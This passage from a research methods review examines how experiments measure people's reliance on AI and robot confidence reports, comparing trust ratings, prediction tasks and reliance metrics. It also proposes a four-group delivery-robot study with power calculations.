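| Steyvers and colleagues, 2024 | Wording of a chatbot's answer | 301 | Other wordings | Estimated chance that each answer was right | Own answer to the question | A wrong answer |
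| Behzad and colleagues, 2025 | Confidence, or accuracy for similar people | 272 online | No AI; answer only; overall accuracy | Self-rated understanding | Accepting the answer | Lower bonus |
| Warren and colleagues, 2026 | Certainty percentage, with or without reasons | 208 | Percentage without reasons | None reported | Using the verdict or choosing more research | None |

No experiment combined the strictest control with the most direct test of comprehension. The grid-world study compared informed reports with random ones but didn't ask participants for probability estimates, while the chatbot study asked for estimates but didn't make that comparison. In six of the ten experiments, researchers either didn't test comprehension or relied on self-ratings or a quiz about the instructions. They had plenty of alternatives, since Norton and colleagues list 14 measures of human understanding,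 including how long a person takes to grasp a message and whether they then change their commands to the robot.

The comparison groups also differ, so "the effect of a confidence report" means different things in different papers. McGuirl and Sarter measured what a report of current confidence adds for pilots who already know the system's average reliability, while Conlon and colleagues measured what a confidence label adds for people who know nothing about the robot. The effect Conlon and colleagues measured could easily be larger even if the two reports were equally good.

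Experimenters also gave people different amounts of practice and feedback. Kunze and colleagues' drivers each faced one takeover, and the grid-world players did eight drives. Behzad and colleagues' participants judged 50 people, including practice cases, and learned the right answer after each one. A report that seems useless over eight decisions might become useful over 50, once people have learned how much to trust its numbers.

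Such differences are common in the wider research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 15 used a working AI system and seven used a simulated one. They classify the effect of the researchers' interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven cases, negative in five, and absent or unclear in six. The studies also scored reliance in different ways, so these counts can't settle whether such interventions work.

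### Trust ratings and what people do

Researchers like trust questionnaires because they are cheap and work with almost any system. The questionnaires are a reasonable measure of a report's success only if people who trust a robot more also use it more. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) tested this link with 400 people playing an online game about a drone.

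In the first task, the drone searched for targets at one of two locations. One might have more targets but worse weather. Participants could let the drone choose, or give up 3 points and choose the location themselves. Drones varied in how well they coped with bad weather and how much risk they took. After five searches, participants made similar decisions about mapping and firefighting, this time without seeing the results. Along the way, they rated the drone's ability, its tendency to take risks, and their overall trust in it. High scorers had a chance to win an extra $10.

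Xie and colleagues told half the participants that another person was controlling the drone, although software always controlled it. These participants reported significantly more trust but didn't hand over control significantly more often (*p* = .32). A researcher with only the questionnaire would have expected a difference in behaviour that the experiment didn't find.

The rest of the analysis concerns the 200 people who knew they were working with a robot. Xie and colleagues built a statistical model of these participants' decisions from overall trust, the drone's perceived ability and risk-taking, and each person's own preference, and compared it with a model that used trust alone. The trust-only model scored 82 points worse on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and unnecessary complexity. A gap of 10 is usually considered large.

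The match between the drone's habits and the person's preferences explains much of this gap. In the full model, when a drone's perceived risk-taking rises by half the scale, the odds of delegation roughly triple among people who prefer the riskier option and fall by about 60% among people who prefer the safer one. A single trust score is poorly suited to capturing this, because the same drone suits one person and not the other. Leaving perceived risk-taking out of the model worsened its score by 84 points, compared with 39 for leaving out perceived ability.

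This matters for competency reports because they usually cover only ability. Someone may understand that a drone has a 90% chance of reaching the riskier location and still take control because she wants it to go to the other one. An experimenter would be wrong to count this as ignoring the report. The simplest precaution is to give the robot and the participant the same goal and explain this to the participant.

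Trust ratings still carry some information. In Xie and colleagues' full model, the part of trust that ability and risk-taking didn't explain helped predict delegation. Sun reports that trust ratings in the fact-checking experiment accounted for 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's verdicts. Trust ratings are therefore a useful supplement, but they don't show whether people followed the AI at the right times.

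### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

A second shortcut is to ask people to predict what an AI will do, as Verma and colleagues did with the Zelda game, and assume that those who predict well would also use the AI well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues checked this assumption by running a prediction task and a real decision task with the same material in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020).

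The study used 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgement either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves: 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw the answer alone and 18 had no AI. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

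| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar plates (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct when the AI erred, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

Trust and preference reversed between the two tasks. In the prediction task, people predicted the AI's output equally well with either explanation. In the decision task, they overcame the AI's errors much more often when it showed similar plates than when it listed ingredients (*p* = .01), yet they trusted it more when it listed ingredients. A designer who relied on trust ratings from the decision task would therefore have chosen the explanation that was worse at exposing mistakes.

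Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from attention. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can make a decision while barely looking at the explanation. In a small follow-up that supports this, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, much like the people in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed.

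Buçinca and colleagues recruited people separately for the two tasks and paid them different amounts ($2 and $5), so the task may not be the only reason the results differed. However, they repeated both experiments and found the same main results. The study covers one topic and two kinds of explanation, so it shows that prediction tasks can mislead, but not how often they do. Prediction tasks are still a fair way to test what people know about an agent, as long as nobody treats the score as evidence about decisions.

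### Two ways to score reliance

Studies that observe real decisions can use a simple score, the share of decisions in which the person ends up agreeing with the AI, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. This score rises whenever people accept more advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that separate the cases. Both need the two-step procedure, with an answer before and after the AI's advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the definitions, which amount to:

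- *Relative AI reliance* = wrong first answers that the person corrected by following the AI ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* = right first answers that the person kept against the AI's advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who always knew which answer was right would score 100% on both, while always following the AI would give 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

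Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately is useful because a design can improve one and harm the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The estimates were very imprecise, with intervals of 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise and 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall.

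A single overall score can hide whether people got better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

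When a question has more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers, which complicates scoring. For its logic questions, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, on the grounds that the person would have learned more by working alone. That choice is defensible, but a researcher who leaves such cases out will get different scores from the same behaviour.

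The main objection to these ratios is that they judge each decision by how it turned out. Guo and colleagues compare a person's score with what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved using the same information. Their method uses four quantities:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the better of two simple policies: always following the AI, or always keeping one's own answer.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the expected score of someone who makes the best possible use of the information on each case.
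- *R*ₘ is the best expected score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participant did.
- *B* is the participant's own score.

They then split the participant's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

The first part is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

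Suppose a participant answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. She and the AI agree on 60, and both are right on 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40, so exactly one of them is right each time, and the AI's displayed confidence is the only clue to which one. The AI is right in 16 of the 20 disagreements where it displays high confidence and in 8 of the 20 where it displays low confidence.

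| | The participant | Best use of the confidence figure |
|---|---|---|
| Times she follows the AI, high confidence | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Times she follows the AI, low confidence | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 24 (67%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Right answers in 100 | 73 | 78 |

The participant failed to adopt eight right answers, which gives her a relative AI reliance of 67%. The best policy scores the same, because nobody can tell from the display which low-confidence answers are right. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios describe her behaviour accurately, but they don't show how much better she could have done.

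In Guo and colleagues' method, the baseline is 74, because always following the AI gives 50 + 24 right answers. The benchmark is 78. The participant followed the AI in 25 disagreements. The best way to follow it that often is to do so in all 20 high-confidence cases and five low-confidence ones, which gives 50 + 16 + 2 + 9 = 77 right answers on average. Her reliance loss is therefore (78 − 77)/(78 − 74) = 0.25, and her discrimination loss is (77 − 73)/(78 − 74) = 1.

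She lost one right answer by following the AI slightly too often and four by following it in the wrong cases. She therefore needs to pay more attention to the confidence figure, and urging her to be more sceptical would do little good.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis of that study's logic questions confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this caused very little of their performance loss, most of which came from poor discrimination. In a second dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them, so that experiment could hardly have shown people and AI doing better together, whatever the display.

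The benchmark can be hard to compute, though. When every case is a different document, a researcher can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. In their main analyses, Guo and colleagues treat the observed outcomes as the true chances, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker see the answers. They acknowledge that this overestimates the benchmark, and they checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases. The fractions also become unstable when the benchmark is barely above the baseline, since a single answer can then look like an enormous loss, so it is safer to report the points lost as well.

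Guo and colleagues' method is the better choice for a simulated task, because the researcher sets the probabilities and can compute the benchmark exactly. It also suits robots better, because a person deciding whether to send a robot has no first answer to revise but does have an alternative with a known value. Still, the two ratios are easy to compute when participants give a first answer, and reporting them makes a study easier to compare with others.

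Neither method shows why someone followed the AI in the wrong cases. To find out, the researcher has to ask people what they believe before they choose.

### A study with four groups

A stronger study of competency reports could combine the random control from the grid world with the probability estimates from the chatbot experiments. A simulated delivery robot is enough to show how it would work:

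1. *Set the payoffs.* A delivery by the robot earns 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The participant can instead deliver by hand for a certain 50 points. Points convert to money.
2. *Set the robot's chances.* The true chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, equally often. Always sending the robot then earns 50 points on average, as does never sending it. Someone who knew the true chances would send it only at 60% and 80%, and would average 60.
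3. *Assign people to groups by chance.* One group gets no report. The second gets informed reports, which the robot computes from its own, imperfect simulations. The third gets random reports. The fourth gets perfectly accurate reports, which state the true chance that the researcher set.
4. *Ask for an estimate.* Before each choice, the participant answers a question such as "Out of 100 deliveries like this one, how many would the robot complete?"
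5. *Record the choice* and how long it took.
6. *Score the choice by the true chance.* Sending a robot with an 80% chance scores 80 points in the analysis, even if it happens to drop the crate. This removes luck from the comparison, although participants are still paid for what actually happens.

A "perfectly accurate" report gives the correct probability, not the outcome, so a robot with a reported 60% chance of success still fails four times in ten. The random reports should be made by shuffling the informed reports among the deliveries. In the grid-world study, the two groups saw different mixtures of labels. Shuffling gives both groups the same mixture, so the only difference is whether each report belongs to the delivery it accompanies.

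Participants should also see part of the map, as they did in the grid world. Otherwise they would have no useful information of their own for a random report to override, so it couldn't do much harm.

Suppose the groups average 52 points with no report, 51 with random reports, 55 with informed reports and 57 with perfectly accurate ones. Each comparison then has a clear meaning:

| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
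|---|---|---|
| Random reports against no report | −1 | The effect of seeing any report at all |
| Informed against random reports | +4 | The value of the information in the report |
| Perfectly accurate against informed reports | +2 | The cost of the robot's mistakes about itself |
| Best possible score against perfectly accurate reports | +3 | The cost of how people read and use reports |

These numbers would help an engineer decide what to fix. Better self-assessment could add at most about 2 points unless people also changed how they used the reports, and better presentation or training could add up to 3 more. None of the ten experiments in the opening table included a group that received perfectly accurate reports, so none allows this comparison.

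### Telling three failures apart

Researchers can use the estimates to diagnose individual decisions. In the next table, three participants make the same poor choice. Each sends a robot that has a 30% chance of success, which is worth 30 points on average instead of 50.

| | Report | Her estimate | Her choice | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 30% | 60% | Sends the robot | She misread the report |
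| Participant B | 30% | 30% | Sends the robot | She understood the report but ignored it |
| Participant C | 70% | 70% | Sends the robot | She faithfully followed a wrong report |

The researcher can add up these losses over many deliveries with three subtractions:

- loss from the report = points from the best choice − points from following the report
- loss from misreading = points from following the report − points from following her own estimate
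- loss from inaction = points from following her own estimate − points from her actual choice

The three parts always sum to the total loss. For participant A they are 0, 20 and 0, for B they are 0, 0 and 20, and for C they are 20, 0 and 0. A part can also be negative, for example when someone misreads a wrong report and gets the right answer by luck. By counting the negative value, the researcher avoids giving her credit for understanding the report.

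The diagnosis needs several deliveries per person because a single decision is too ambiguous. An estimate far from the report may mean that the participant didn't believe the robot or that she misread the scale. If she misreads the scale but believes the robot, her estimates should still rise when the report rises, whereas they will stay much the same if she disbelieves it. The researcher can also occasionally ask her what the robot reported, to tell whether she failed to read the number or decided to discount it.

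Participants who seem not to act on a report may also simply dislike risk. Offering them a few choices between a certain 50 points and a spin of a wheel with known odds would show the odds at which each participant starts to gamble. The researcher can then use those odds, instead of 50%, as that participant's threshold.

Finally, asking for an estimate may change behaviour by making people study a report they would normally skim, as thinking aloud could in Buçinca and colleagues' study. Half the participants in each group should therefore choose without giving estimates. If they choose as well as the others, the question probably had little effect on people's choices. If they choose worse, simply asking people to stop and estimate helps them.

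### How many people, and how many deliveries each

Repeated decisions by one person carry less information than the same number of decisions by different people, because a cautious participant tends to be cautious every time. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same person. A correlation of 0 means that one decision says nothing about the person's others, and 1 means that they are all alike.

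An experiment the size of the grid-world study has 155 people with eight trials each, or 1,240 trials. If the correlation between trials from the same person is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, and the 1,240 trials carry as much information as about 517 independent ones. An analysis that treats all the trials as independent will make its margins of error too small by a factor of about 1.5.

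Extra people help much more than extra trials:

| People | Trials each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 8 | 1,240 | 517 |
| 155 | 16 | 2,480 | 620 |
| 310 | 8 | 2,480 | 1,033 |

However many trials they did, 155 people could never provide more than 775 independent trials' worth of information at this correlation.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good choices from 70% with random reports to 80% with informed ones, the four-group study needs about 290 independent choices per group by the standard formula. At eight trials per person, that means 290 × 2.4 / 8 = 87 people per group, or 348 in all. With 155 people split across the four groups, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points or more. Twenty trials per person would reduce the requirement slightly, to about 70 people per group, and would also show each person's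 estimates much more clearly, so the longer session is probably worth it.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that researchers should check in a small pilot study. The correction applies only to comparisons between different people. When the same person tries two kinds of report, her caution affects both sets of choices and largely cancels out. A *mixed-effects model* accounts for repeated choices by allowing each person a different starting tendency. Xie and colleagues used one that also allowed for some scenarios being more inviting than others. A delivery study should do the same, because many participants will see the same maps.

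### Plans, experts and longer use

A study with four groups and several measures has many chances to produce a false positive. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant even if the reports have no effect. Researchers can reduce this risk through *preregistration*, which means publishing their main hypothesis, sample size, exclusions and statistical tests before they collect any data. Here the main test should compare the average points people earn with informed reports and with random ones, because that measures the value of the information most directly. A published plan also lets readers check whether the researchers chose their comparisons before they saw the results.

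The plan should also name one main reliance score. In a recent review, Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers need to agree on objective measures so that they can compare results. Until they do, publishing the raw decisions as well would let others compute the other scores.

Of the studies in that review, 20 used novices and only two used people with relevant expertise. Online participants are easy to recruit in the hundreds, which a four-group comparison requires. But an expert may have information that the machine lacks, and a report of low confidence helps most when the user has a better basis for deciding. Experts may also have habits that novices lack, such as checking an instrument before acting on any warning. Results from novices could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of these reports on experts.

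Researchers could run the four groups online first, then test the most informative comparison with a smaller number of experts. Because experts are scarce, each could work with both informed and random reports in a simulator. The random reports would have to stay in the simulator, since giving a pilot made-up confidence figures in a real aircraft would be dangerous. The researchers should also tell participants afterwards which reports were random, so that nobody returns to work with a mistaken idea of how far to trust such reports.

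Eight deliveries, or even 20, are also too few to show how people would treat a robot they used every day. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time has a 66% chance of completing eight deliveries without a failure, so most participants would never see it fail. Over 100 deliveries, that chance falls below 1%. People who work with the robot for a month can therefore learn how reliable its reports are, but they may also stop reading them.

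To find out which happens, researchers could spread the same task over weekly sessions and lower the robot's reliability halfway through without telling participants. The robot's reports would reflect the change immediately for one group but stay the same for another. If people in the first group adjusted their choices straight away, they would evidently still be reading the reports. The second group would show how many failures it takes before people stop believing the outdated reports. Researchers should also count dropouts in each group, because people who find the reports tiresome may be the first to leave.
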